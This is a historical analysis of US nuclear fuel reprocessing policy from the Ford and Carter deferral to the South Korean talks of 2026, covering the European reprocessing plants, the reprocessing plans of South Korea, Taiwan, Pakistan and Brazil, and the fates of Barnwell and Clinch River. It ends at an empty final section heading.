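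West Germany's dispute with the United States was more about exports and unequal treatment than about Gorleben. In January 1977 Vice President Mondale asked Schmidt to reconsider including reprocessing technology in West Germany's sale to Brazil, and Schmidt refused to break the contract. The 1978 act's threat to cut off Euratom's fuel added to the German complaint of unequal treatment. West Germany and France also resisted an American proposal that suppliers sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors.

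### The foreign customers

La Hague and THORP were expensive, and foreign utilities agreed to pay part of the construction cost in advance. Japan was the biggest customer. Its utilities contracted to pay 27 per cent of the cost of building the new French and British plants, although their fuel, about 5,600 tonnes before 2000, would use only 24 per cent of the planned capacity. The PRC paper put their share of construction at roughly $335 million and their reprocessing charges at $2.2 billion, and said both figures had probably doubled since. The Japanese had paid $110 million of the charges on signing. They had also given the French $100 million to $200 million towards construction.

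Cogema planned to serve Germany, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland, Spain and Italy as well. Shore valued BNFL's Japanese contract at £200 million or more and said European contracts might be worth as much again. Shipping Japanese fuel to Windscale and La Hague could bring in another £200–250 million. Foreign work also allowed a plant twice the size Britain needed, which lowered the cost per tonne.

This money probably mattered more to the British decision than to the French one. Speth thought that losing it might not stop France, which wanted plutonium for breeders. He thought it would discourage Britain, which he said was in the business for foreign revenue. Shore's own figures support this view. Britain had enough plutonium, and the case for handling its own fuel justified a 600-tonne plant.

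The American withdrawal does not appear to have given the Europeans this business. The British government had approved foreign reprocessing contracts in principle in March 1976, seven months before Ford's announcement and more than a year before Carter's, and negotiations with customers had started even earlier. At the time, the United States had no commercial reprocessing plant in operation, and its only real prospect was Barnwell.

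Barnwell would also have had little room for foreign fuel. Carter estimated that a plant of that kind could serve about fifty large reactors, and the United States already had 64 commercial nuclear plants by May 1977, according to *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy* (Bell, 1977). Many of these were small, but far larger ones were under construction. American utilities that could not use Barnwell stored their fuel at home, so the deferral sent no American customers to Cogema or BNFL.

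Bell reported that some supplier countries feared Carter's policy would destroy their reprocessing trade and cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. They had good reason, since much of the fuel they hoped to receive needed American approval before it could be shipped. The deferral did remove a possible long-term competitor, since the United States might otherwise have built more plants than it needed. But the threat to the Japanese contracts was more immediate than this benefit.

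Other events did more than the US deferral to bring orders to European reprocessors. West Germany's waste law required utilities to make arrangements for their spent fuel, and the defeat of the proposed Gorleben reprocessing plant left them more dependent on plants abroad. American pressure on Japan also helped the European plants. The Tokai agreement had discouraged Japan from taking major steps towards a second plant of its own, and the PRC paper noted that postponing that plant would keep Japan dependent on its European contracts. To the extent that the United States enlarged the European market, it did so mainly through this pressure on Japan, and its own deferral contributed very little.

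### The approvals that Washington kept granting

Countries outside Euratom, in practice Japan, Sweden, Spain and Switzerland, still needed American consent to send spent fuel of American origin to France or Britain. Officials called these approvals MB-10s, after the form used.

On 30 December 1976, two months after Ford had said that reprocessing should not proceed without good reason, the Energy Research and Development Administration approved requests from Japan, Spain and Switzerland to move fuel. Bell found almost no background information in the agency's public files. The countries had apparently claimed that their reactors might have to shut down if the fuel was not moved, but nothing on the public record showed that anyone had checked this. The agency applied five criteria, including acceptable use and adequate security, but none required it to assess the risk of proliferation. Environmental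 groups petitioned for proper rules in spring 1977.

In September 1978, Carter's officials settled on two grounds for approving requests to send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing. A country qualified if its storage ponds were congested and it had tried to enlarge them. It also qualified if the fuel was covered by a contract signed before April 1977 and the country was helping with American non-proliferation aims. Yet in February 1980, Vance and Smith told Carter that the United States had not refused a single request.

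David Owen, the British Foreign Secretary, quoted to the Commons Carter's remark in a television interview on 2 May 1977 that he thought other countries would be permitted to go on reprocessing American-supplied fuel. After that interview, Joseph Nye of the State Department had warned that BNFL could not count on automatic approvals for a new plant. But Michael Heseltine, speaking for the Conservatives, pointed out that the United States had granted several approvals at almost the same time as Parker's report came out, and asked whether people were right to assume that more would follow.

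The approvals made the American message hard to believe, because Washington was telling the world to avoid separating plutonium for civil use while clearing shipments from customers that two of the largest new plants depended on. If it had refused, a reactor with full ponds might have had to shut down, and Japanese utilities would have lost money on contracts they had signed before the policy changed. By May 1980, Washington had still not approved the return of any plutonium from Europe to the customers, although requests were pending.

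### INFCE and the American policy papers of 1980

INFCE, which Carter had hoped would turn governments away from plutonium, held its last plenary meeting in February 1980. Participants generally supported him on one important point, agreeing that burning plutonium in ordinary reactors brought little or no economic advantage at the uranium prices of the time. But the study found no technical change that would remove most of the danger from reprocessing, and it did not rank fuel cycles by risk, as the National Security Archive notes. Participants wanted to keep the breeder option open for countries with large electricity grids, and they preferred a few large reprocessing plants to many small ones. Smith admitted that where governments disagreed, usually only a small minority shared the American view. He thought the study's forecasts of nuclear growth were far too high and made breeders seem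 more urgent than they were.

Smith had meanwhile decided that the policy should change. He told Carter in a memorandum on 16 February that the allies' breeder programmes would continue whether or not the United States agreed, and that its objections only made it look like an unreliable supplier. He proposed to approve reprocessing and plutonium use for those programmes several years at a time. In return, the allies would put off burning plutonium commercially in ordinary reactors, support international storage of surplus plutonium and sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. Vance endorsed the memorandum, as did the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which in 1976 had made the fullest case for American restraint as an example to others.

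The obvious complaint was that such a policy favoured rich allies. Smith (1980) replied in *PRC Meeting April 9*, a briefing for Vance, that non-proliferation policy had always discriminated, starting with the treaty's division between states with and without nuclear weapons. If Washington insisted on equal treatment, it would have to stop all exports or treat Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany. He suggested distinguishing between countries by the size of their electricity grids and nuclear programmes, since INFCE had found that breeders made sense only for large ones.

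White House officials were not satisfied. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, said it was clear what the United States would give up but not what it would get. Vance asked for a paper with more options and then resigned over the attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. The result was the decision paper of 12 May, to which Speth added a proposal of his own in June:

| Proposal | What Washington would allow | Main argument for it |
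|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | Individual fuel transfers, case by case | Avoids endorsing plutonium; demand for it may fall anyway |
| Limited accommodation | Reprocessing and plutonium use for Euratom and Japanese breeder and advanced-reactor programmes substantially committed before April 1977 | Fair to existing programmes; treats later ones as premature |
| Wider accommodation | The same for programmes committed over the next ten years in low-risk, advanced countries | Best chance of agreement with Euratom and Japan |
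| Speth's proposal | Only what pre-1977 contracts and existing breeder projects needed, with storage-based approvals ending by 1985 | Allies are less committed than they claim |

Under both forms of accommodation, the United States would accept that allied breeder research would continue. The drafters argued that American leverage was already fading. Without new controls over Euratom, more than 70 per cent of European and Japanese spent fuel would be free of American control by 2000, and even with new controls the United States would control only about half. They also thought it unfair to penalise Japan, which had cooperated more than the Europeans, for a trade that Washington could not stop within Europe.

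Everyone in the argument worried about surplus plutonium, but the size of the future surplus was uncertain. If the new plants broke down as often as the old ones had, Europe and Japan might have little or no surplus in 2000. If every reprocessing plant and breeder ran exactly to plan, they could have more than 350 tonnes beyond what their breeders and advanced reactors needed, enough for over 43,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The intermediate estimate was about 160 tonnes.

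Oplinger called the proposed change a surrender. Existing approvals gave the allies enough plutonium for reasonable research, he wrote, and he saw little sign that their governments, as opposed to their nuclear agencies, thought the matter urgent. He argued that any one of the large plants planned in France, Britain and Japan would produce far more plutonium than all the world's breeder programmes could use. The plutonium's owners would then burn the surplus in ordinary reactors simply because they had it. Oplinger was applying the theory of example to the allies, since he expected other countries to copy them.

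He wanted to use the consent rights that Smith proposed to relax. The two sides disagreed about how much those rights were worth:

- The drafters of the May paper said that Japanese fuel made up 24 per cent of the new European plants' planned capacity, and that Japan would bear over 90 per cent of the effect of American controls. On those figures Washington controlled about 27 per cent of the fuel.
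- Speth calculated that using its rights over Japan, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland would cost the plants about 40 per cent of their potential revenue.
- Oplinger claimed that more than half of the fuel that the plants could reprocess was under American control.

Speth's figure is plausible because foreign customers paid high prices, so 27 per cent of the fuel could bring in a larger share of the revenue. Oplinger did not explain his figure, which is hard to reconcile with the others unless the plants ran well below capacity. Even the lowest figure represented enough foreign business to matter to BNFL. Losing that business was much less likely to stop Cogema, and trying to stop Cogema this way would have hurt the Japanese.

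Speth still considered the American example a "potent force" and believed that by moving first the United States had persuaded others to put off burning plutonium in ordinary reactors. The example probably did draw attention to the question, but INFCE's participants had also agreed that using plutonium this way saved little or no money, which was a reason to wait whatever the Americans did. His own programme also called for the United States to build perhaps five improved light-water reactors that would use uranium about twice as efficiently, and to sell the design abroad in the 1990s. He expected them to undercut breeders as wide-bodied jets had undercut supersonic airliners. He would also have offered BNFL and Cogema a share of future enrichment work if they postponed their new reprocessing plants.

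Robert Gallucci of the State Department's policy planning staff objected on different grounds. In a critique that the National Security Archive has published, he denied that a move to breeders was inevitable. He also warned that retreating from the 1977 policy would make other countries doubt the American commitment to non-proliferation, so the United States might lose the influence that Smith hoped to gain.

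Carter let Smith explore the idea with European and Japanese officials that summer, but they had reached no agreement when Carter lost the 1980 election. By the time Reagan offered long-term approvals in 1982, Superphénix was under construction, La Hague was expanding, and BNFL had its foreign contracts.

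## South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Brazil: reprocessing plans that were stopped

South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Brazil all had reprocessing plans in the mid-1970s, and all four lost them or gave them up. Ford's advisers had predicted that American restraint would make it easier to talk countries suspected of wanting weapons out of reprocessing, because they could no longer accuse the United States of hypocrisy. But South Korea and Taiwan had already agreed to drop their plans before Ford's statement of 28 October 1976 and Carter's of 7 April 1977.

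| State | Plan and supplier | How it ended | Timing | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Pilot plant from France | Seoul cancelled it in January 1976 | Nine months before Ford's statement | Suspended its weapons programme in December 1976, though some work continued |
| Taiwan | Small laboratory of its own, with foreign equipment | Promised in September 1976 not to reprocess; dismantled the laboratory in 1977 | Promise came about six weeks before Ford's statement | Secretly resumed plutonium work in the 1980s |
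| Pakistan | Plant at Chashma from France | France withdrew in August 1978 | Sixteen months after Carter's announcement | Made its first bombs from enriched uranium |
| Brazil | Pilot plant from West Germany | Never built; the plan lapsed in the 1980s | Years after both | Enriched uranium in a secret military programme |

### South Korea

President Park Chung Hee wanted nuclear weapons because he doubted that US troops would stay to defend South Korea. In 1970 the Nixon administration had decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 stationed there. According to a secret report to Kissinger, reproduced in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), Park told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977.

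South Korea's scientists needed plutonium, and France was willing to sell them a plant to separate it. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) dates the contract with the French engineering company SGN to 12 April 1975. The French atomic energy commission strongly supported such exports, which helped pay for its own nuclear development. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that spring, largely because Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it power reactors.

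Washington had two sources of strong leverage over Seoul. It had a consent right over American fuel, a right Seoul acknowledged during the summer, and the US Export-Import Bank was about to help finance Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, State Department officials proposed to warn Seoul that it would lose $249 million in credits for Kori-2 if it went ahead with the French plant. As an inducement, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, could offer support for talks on a plant shared by several countries in the region.

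Seoul refused twice that autumn. Its officials called the plant a training laboratory, too small to produce material for weapons. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that in a year of uninterrupted operation it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium, which by the IAEA's measure is enough for two bombs. The Korean ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating". The Koreans had a better argument, which was that Japan was getting a much larger plant from the French without American protest. Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea. But he told Washington that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

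The double standard that most angered the Koreans was American tolerance of Japan's plant at Tokai, which Carter allowed to start in September 1977. Stopping work at Barnwell would not have addressed this complaint, which weakens the 1976 forecast. But officials of the Korean Atomic Energy Research Institute did raise the kind of objection that Ford's advisers had in mind. They questioned whether Washington could keep Korea out of "a legitimate business aspect of nuclear power". At the time, an American company was building a plant to enter that business.

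Canada and France helped to end the deadlock. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) says that Canada told Seoul it could not sell its reactors without an assurance that the French plant would not be built. President Giscard d'Estaing held back his approval of SGN's project. In Choi and Lee's account, Giscard wanted American help with missiles and an advanced computer, but he could not openly break the contract without angering the Gaullists in his government, so he asked Ford to make the Koreans cancel it. A French official had already told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object to a cancellation if SGN's costs were covered. In December 1975 SGN told a Korean official that Giscard was delaying because he doubted that the plant's purpose was entirely peaceful.

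On 14 January 1976 South Korea's deputy prime minister told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its position. *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976) adds that the science minister now recognised the prohibitive cost of a national plant, but that Seoul still wanted assurances of American help. South Korea cancelled the contract later that month. HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

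When South Korea dropped its reprocessing plan in January 1976, American policy still assumed that private companies would reprocess spent fuel in the United States. Washington therefore achieved its clearest success before it had restrained its own reprocessing. Ford's advisers predicted in September that American restraint would help with South Korea, but by then it could only help prevent a second attempt.

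Park had not given up on nuclear weapons. According to a CIA report cited in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, he suspended his weapons programme in December 1976, after Ford's statement, because of immense American pressure. Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff had warned Kissinger in 1975 that stopping the French plant would not remove South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb. Carter then strengthened those reasons by planning to withdraw American ground troops, a plan he suspended in 1979.

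### Taiwan

Taiwan's leaders had a similar motive, because China had tested a bomb in 1964 and by the 1970s the United States was moving towards recognising the government in Beijing. Taiwan's nuclear research institute operated a Canadian research reactor of the type India had used to make its plutonium, and it was building a small reprocessing laboratory nearby. In 1973 American officials had helped block the purchase of a larger plant from West Germany.

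In September 1976, after newspaper reports that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing, its government promised Washington in writing that it would not do so. The promise did not satisfy American officials, who demanded in early 1977 that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory. Taiwan, which relied on the United States for arms and reactor fuel, complied.

Direct American demands are enough to explain both steps. The written promise came before either announcement, and the United States would have had reason to insist on dismantling the laboratory whatever it did at Barnwell. Taiwan's scientists secretly resumed work on plutonium separation in the 1980s. Washington stopped them in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of the institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. It also had the research reactor shut down.

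### Pakistan

Pakistan was a better test because its French contract was still in force when both presidents spoke. Kissinger had protested to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, in March 1976. Sauvagnargues replied that the sale followed the principles the suppliers had agreed on in London and that France saw no reason not to sign the necessary agreements that week. The US State Department's *France, 1973–1976* quotes his complaint that the American "campaign against our nuclear exports" seemed tendentious.

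Washington had given priority to South Korea. In talking points prepared for the French ambassador and published by the National Security Archive, American officials wrote that they were also concerned about Pakistan, but that evidence of a covert South Korean programme and the danger of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula justified a strong effort to stop the sale to South Korea.

Kissinger visited Pakistan in August 1976, where he offered attack aircraft and warned that Congress might cut off aid. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto kept the contract, as did General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who overthrew him in July 1977. Carter withdrew the offer of aircraft and suspended new economic aid, but Pakistan still would not give up the plant.

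Before withdrawing from the deal, France asked Pakistan to accept a modified plant that would use coprocessing, as American negotiators had wanted at Tokai. Pakistan refused, and in August 1978 Zia announced that France would not supply the plant as agreed. The American example did not persuade Pakistan to give up the plant, and if it helped at all, it did so by making France more willing to lose the sale.

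Pakistan already had another route to a bomb when it lost the French plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, returned home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs. Centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that raise the share of uranium-235, and a country with enough of them can make bomb material without plutonium. Khan was running his own laboratory by July 1976, three months before Ford's statement. Losing the French plant made enrichment more important to Pakistan.

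Carter cut off aid to Pakistan again in April 1979 because of its enrichment programme. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed on a large new aid package while the enrichment work continued. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and later also made plutonium for weapons, using its own reactors and reprocessing facilities.

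### Brazil

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. American officials tried to change the agreement through both governments. Early in April 1977 the State Department was still trying to get Brazil to give up reprocessing and enrichment, "or more likely just reprocessing", in return for assured American fuel.

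The American offer of a fuel guarantee was weaker than it looked, because Brazil would need it less if the German enrichment plant worked as planned and eventually let Brazil fuel some of its own reactors. Brazil had also not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it strongly resisted any treaty commitment to open all its future nuclear sites to inspection. The State Department therefore preferred a bilateral agreement, with the understanding that American supplies would stop if Brazil acquired an uninspected plant. Brazil and West Germany both refused to give up their contract.

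Cost stopped Brazil's plans after American diplomacy had failed to. The German enrichment process proved disappointing, and a debt crisis in the early 1980s left Brazil unable to pay for most of its nuclear plans. Only one of the eight reactors has ever operated. The pilot reprocessing plant never got beyond the design stage. Brazil's navy meanwhile developed centrifuges in secret, and in 1987 the government announced that Brazil had mastered enrichment.

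Neither presidential announcement had an obvious effect on these events. Brazil did not follow the American example on plutonium, and it acquired the other technology that the US government had wanted to keep from it.

### The French and West German export halts

France and West Germany were hard to influence because they were American allies as well as commercial rivals. Sarkar (2018) writes that nuclear exports were lucrative for both countries and that they often opposed American efforts to tighten controls in the London suppliers' group. A paper in the Ford Library's files on President Ford's nuclear statement called the United States "ineffective" in trying to dissuade them from going ahead with their sales to Pakistan and Brazil.

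France announced in December 1976, seven weeks after Ford's statement, that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976) reported that the French council on nuclear policy also promised fuel to every country that bought a French power reactor, so that buyers would not need their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. Ford had offered American customers the same inducement. West Germany stopped licensing new exports of reprocessing technology in June 1977, about two months after Carter's announcement.

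France's halt came after Ford had asked for one, which fits the theory that American restraint made exporters more willing to hold back. But French policy had already been changing for more than a year. Giscard had held up the Korean project in 1975, and France had helped complete the suppliers' guidelines, which called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Giscard set up the nuclear policy council in September 1976, before Ford spoke. Choi and Lee argue that he also expected closer cooperation on non-proliferation to bring American help for France's own missiles and nuclear weapons. For these reasons, France might have stopped selling reprocessing plants even if Barnwell had opened on schedule.

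Neither halt covered the contracts with Pakistan and Brazil. The value of the halts was in preventing other countries from buying plants later, and nobody can count how many plants that was. France continued to supply reprocessing technology to Japan, which already had a plant.

### Example and pressure

Choi and Lee's survey of historians gives several explanations for the South Korean cancellation, none of which depends on what Americans did with their own spent fuel. Many historians emphasise American threats and security guarantees. Others think that Park was ready to give up the plant and held out for better terms. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan depended too heavily on a world market led by the United States to risk being shut out of it. Choi and Lee add that South Korea gave way once it realised that the French president would not honour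 the contract.

The timing supports this view, but South Korea was easy to pressure. It depended on American troops, credit and fuel, and its supplier was willing to drop the contract. Threats and offers worked less well on Pakistan, which had fewer ties to the United States, and on Brazil, which had an enrichment plant on order. Even in South Korea and Taiwan, pressure stopped particular plants but did not end the desire for nuclear weapons.

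The opposing argument comes mostly from officials who believed the American example mattered, such as Fred Iklé and Gus Speth. It is most persuasive when applied to the exporters. Before October 1976, the United States was asking France and West Germany to give up sales while it prepared for its own plutonium industry, so they could suspect it of protecting its market position. That suspicion was harder to sustain once the United States had deferred commercial reprocessing, and a French or German leader could agree to a halt without seeming merely to make way for an American competitor.

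Martinez (2002), in *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*, gives a reason to doubt that the public example helped. Earlier administrations, he writes, had worked discreetly with other suppliers, while Carter took a high-profile stand that disparaged any country contributing to proliferation. Martinez thinks this moved the United States away from building a coalition. The South Korean case supports his view, since Washington relied there on private talks with Canada and France. The West German halt fits it less well because it came after Carter had gone public.

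The American deferral probably made it somewhat easier for the French and West German governments to defend their export halts. It may have given France one more reason to abandon the sale to Pakistan, although there is little evidence for this beyond the order of events. It cannot explain the South Korean cancellation or Taiwan's promise, and Brazil's plan would have run out of money even without it.

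### South Korea's demand in 2025 and 2026

South Korea gave up the French plant but kept asking for the right to reprocess. It now runs one of the world's larger nuclear industries, and its spent fuel is filling the storage pools at its power stations. Its officials still resent the long-term consent to reprocess that the United States gave Japan in 1988. A new agreement in 2015 relaxed some American restrictions, but South Korea still needs American consent to reprocess or enrich fuel covered by the agreement.

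In a November 2025 joint fact sheet on a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae Myung, the two governments stated that the United States supported a process that could lead to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. They also stated that it had approved South Korean plans to build nuclear-powered submarines. Early in 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, promised South Korea's foreign minister that he would work actively for quick results, according to KBS World's *Südkorea und USA wollen nach Fortschritten bei Nuklearkooperation streben*.

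Formal talks began in Seoul on 2 June 2026. The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* reported that Seoul had asked to discuss enrichment, reprocessing and submarines. A South Korean spokesman said the enrichment and reprocessing talks were "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and the submarines would need a separate agreement because they involved military use. The two subjects are still hard to separate politically, because Seoul is requesting a civil fuel programme and a military reactor at the same time.

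In July, Yoo Shin-mo (2026) reported in *Korea–US Nuclear Talks in Difficulty* that the working-level negotiations on enrichment and reprocessing had run into trouble and were moving much more slowly than expected. On 14 September, South Korea and the United States were still discussing how to revise their nuclear agreement, according to The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026).

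On 29 October an American official told reporters in Seoul that he saw opportunities to cooperate on enrichment and reprocessing. He did not announce US consent, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* quotes his warning that "there are a lot of issues" still to work through.

South Korea's bargaining position has changed a great deal since 1975, when it needed $249 million in American credits for a single reactor. It has now pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States. A US official described Korean companies as almost mandatory partners in the expansion of nuclear power, according to Park Ji-won (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*. Washington still has its consent right, but it would now have more to lose by threatening South Korea's nuclear industry.

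## American policy after the announcement, 1977 to 2026

Carter's deferral did not bind private companies. Allied-General Nuclear Services had permission to build its reprocessing plant at Barnwell and had applied for a licence to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was independent of the president, had to decide on that licence. Carter's policy became an actual halt only when the commission stopped considering such licences, eight months after his announcement.

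### The regulator stops licensing

The commission had inherited an environmental study begun in 1974, known as GESMO, on whether utilities should use plutonium fuel widely. It was also deciding whether to license individual plants, including Barnwell and a similar one that Westinghouse wanted to build at Anderson, South Carolina. In May 1977 the commission asked Carter how his new policy affected this work. Stuart Eizenstat, his domestic policy adviser, replied in October that the president wanted the work to stop. On 23 December the commission ended the study and most of the licensing proceedings. It promised to reconsider in about two years, once INFCE and a parallel American study were complete.

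Westinghouse, Allied-General and a group of pro-nuclear scientists challenged the halt in court, supported by twenty electricity companies. New York, Texas and Wisconsin supported the commission. Judge Adams (1979), in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, upheld the halt. The commission had reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act required it to consider national security in every licensing decision, so it could consider foreign policy, on which it owed the president "substantial deference". It also saw no point in holding hearings that the new studies might soon make outdated. The court accepted this reasoning but warned that the commission could not leave applications undecided forever. Applicants could return to court if the pause lasted unreasonably long.

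The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stressed that it had not decided whether plutonium fuel was acceptable. Other governments therefore saw an American pause for study, due to end at about the same time as INFCE. Around then, in May 1980, the commission wrote to Eizenstat about the halted proceedings (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980). According to Yannello's later ruling on Barnwell, *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, White House officials still opposed reopening the proceedings because they thought it would harm American non-proliferation policy. That spring Carter's advisers were also debating whether to accept more reprocessing by Europe and Japan.

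### Clinch River and the mixed signal

Carter had less success with the breeder. In November 1977 he vetoed a bill authorising more money for the demonstration plant at Clinch River, which he called unnecessarily expensive and likely to be obsolete when finished. The project continued because Congress kept paying for it through separate spending bills. In May 1979, after the House science committee had again voted to continue the project, he called the reactor "a technological dinosaur". Manufacturers kept making parts, and by 1981 they had finished the sodium tanks and were testing pumps, control rods and heat exchangers, although construction of the reactor had not begun.

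Foreign governments could therefore see two American policies. The president told them that the world could wait for breeders, while his Energy Department was buying components for one. American diplomats could explain that Carter opposed this plant and not breeder research in general, but Congress's votes suggested that the next president might reverse him. A government considering cancelling its own breeder had to ask whether the United States had really given up on breeders.

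American policy on reprocessing was clearer, since no American commercial plant was running or getting a licence. The confusion over Clinch River probably changed few decisions abroad. France, Britain and West Germany had their own reasons to continue, and the American breeder mainly gave them an easy answer to American criticism. The confusion did more harm in the 1977 talks over Tokai, when resistance in Congress was one reason Carter's negotiators needed a deal.

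### Reagan's reversal and the end of Clinch River

In October 1981 Ronald Reagan announced that he was "lifting the indefinite ban" on commercial reprocessing. He could do this by statement because no law had imposed the ban. The deferral had been presidential policy since October 1976, first under Ford and then under Carter. Reagan also promised to remove regulatory obstacles and ordered his officials to go ahead with Clinch River. He did not offer to pay for a commercial reprocessing plant, but he ordered a study of whether the government could buy plutonium for its breeder programme from private companies. Such purchases might have given Barnwell a customer.

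Congress then ended the Clinch River breeder reactor, which Reagan had revived. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission had expected it to cost about $400 million, and private industry had promised $257 million of that. By 1981 the government had spent $1 billion and the estimate had risen to more than $3 billion, so the industry's promise covered less than a tenth of the cost. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put the total as high as $8 billion.

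The electricity would also have been expensive. Analysts estimated in 1981 that a breeder would cost twice as much to build as a light-water reactor of similar size. For breeders to compete, the price of uranium would have had to rise from $25 a pound to nearly $165. In its 1970 study, the Atomic Energy Commission had feared a price of $50 by 2020 if nobody built breeders. That is less than $120 in 1981 money, so even the shortage that the programme was meant to prevent would not have made breeders competitive.

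Conservatives who wanted to cut spending joined environmental groups in opposing the Clinch River breeder reactor, and on 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against giving it more money. Opponents also raised proliferation, but Congress had kept funding the project during the four years that Carter made that argument. Congress ended the funding under Reagan, who supported the reactor, after its estimated cost had multiplied.

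### Why Barnwell closed and nobody replaced it

Barnwell's owners gave up in 1983 too. They sued the government for $500 million, arguing that it had taken their property by refusing to consider their licence application. The Department of Justice, in its brief to the Supreme Court, traced the project to February 1970, when the owners formed the company. They began building a year later. In July 1971 a federal court threw out many of the Atomic Energy Commission's environmental rules, so the plant's regulatory trouble started well before India's test.

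Judge Yannello concluded, for the purposes of his ruling, that the regulator had given up domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" to promote international agreement. But he decided the government owed the owners nothing, because they had known when they invested that the law allowed regulators to refuse a licence on security grounds. The owners appealed as far as the Supreme Court without success. The term "bargaining chip" is too generous, since Carter had given up American reprocessing before negotiating anything in return.

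The licensing halt is enough to explain why Barnwell did not open between 1977 and 1981, but it explains less of what happened after Reagan's statement. The regulator still did not reopen the proceedings, but under the 1979 judgment applicants could challenge a pause that lasted too long. In 1986 the owners accepted that the original halt was lawful to go straight to their claim for compensation. A company that expected to make money from reprocessing would have had reason to seek the licence instead. By then, though, the plant had been closed for three years, and a challenge in 1982 would have been better evidence of what the owners thought it was worth.

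Cost had meanwhile become a stronger objection. Barnwell's owners still had to finish the plant without federal money, and the uranium that recycled fuel would replace was getting cheaper. A. David Rossin, who had worked for a nuclear utility and run the Energy Department's nuclear office under Reagan, argues in *U.S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that utilities had never cared much about small savings on fuel. By his figures, fuel was a quarter of the cost of generating nuclear power, and generation was less than half of what customers paid. Fuel was therefore less than an eighth of the bill, and a plant that cut fuel costs by a tenth would have saved customers about one per cent.

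Rossin thinks utilities wanted reprocessing because it would deal with their waste and later supply fuel for breeder reactors. Both reasons weakened when Congress promised in 1982 that the government would take spent fuel for burial in return for a fee, and then cancelled the Clinch River breeder in 1983. American utilities then had little reason to sign a reprocessing contract, even if someone had offered one.

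Fear of another reversal is harder to measure. Rossin says that three years of uncertainty wiped out the prospect of private investment. The companies around Barnwell had learned how large the losses could be. Nichols (1988), in *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States*, describes a contractor that built an elaborate and costly fleet to carry spent fuel to the plant, but the equipment became useless. After the courts refused to compensate Barnwell's owners, later investors knew that a president could stop their plant and leave them to bear the losses. They would have demanded a higher return for that risk, so fear of reversal would have been part of the cost. A federal guarantee could have removed that fear, but Reagan left the decision to private companies.

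### Clinton's policy and the years without applicants

In September 1993 Bill Clinton announced that the United States did not encourage the civil use of plutonium and would not reprocess for either power or weapons. This went further than Carter's policy, under which the government had continued to separate plutonium for bombs next to Barnwell. But Clinton promised to keep existing American commitments on plutonium use in Western Europe and Japan. The United States was no longer trying to change what its main allies did, and aimed the policy mostly at countries that did not yet reprocess.

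Rossin complained that Clinton had accepted Carter's reasoning and made it harder to dispose of plutonium from dismantled weapons. If Americans had been reprocessing and making MOX fuel commercially, he wrote, they could have burned almost half of this plutonium by then. But weapons plutonium is already separated, so the country needed a MOX factory to burn it, not a reprocessing plant. The Energy Department later began building such a factory at Savannah River but cancelled it in 2018 after spending billions of dollars.

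Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment* notes that President George W. Bush tried to revive reprocessing through his Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which collapsed in 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless worked on licensing rules specific to reprocessing plants. It suspended this work in 2016 because industry showed no interest, and dropped it in 2021 because it did not expect to review an application for another ten to twenty years.

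The abandoned rules are the best evidence on cost, because they would have given companies a clearer route to a licence and none wanted to use it. Memories of Barnwell may have deterred some investors, but a profitable business would probably have attracted at least one applicant in the four decades after Reagan's statement. Tom Clements, who runs Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group near Barnwell, thanked Carter for saving South Carolina from large stores of commercial waste and plutonium (Clements 2024). He credits Carter with a prohibition that has held ever since, but he also calls the financial and technical obstacles to reprocessing insurmountable. If he is right about the obstacles, Carter may have spared the state only a few years of operation, though even that could have left many tonnes of plutonium.

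### The return to reprocessing, 2025 and 2026

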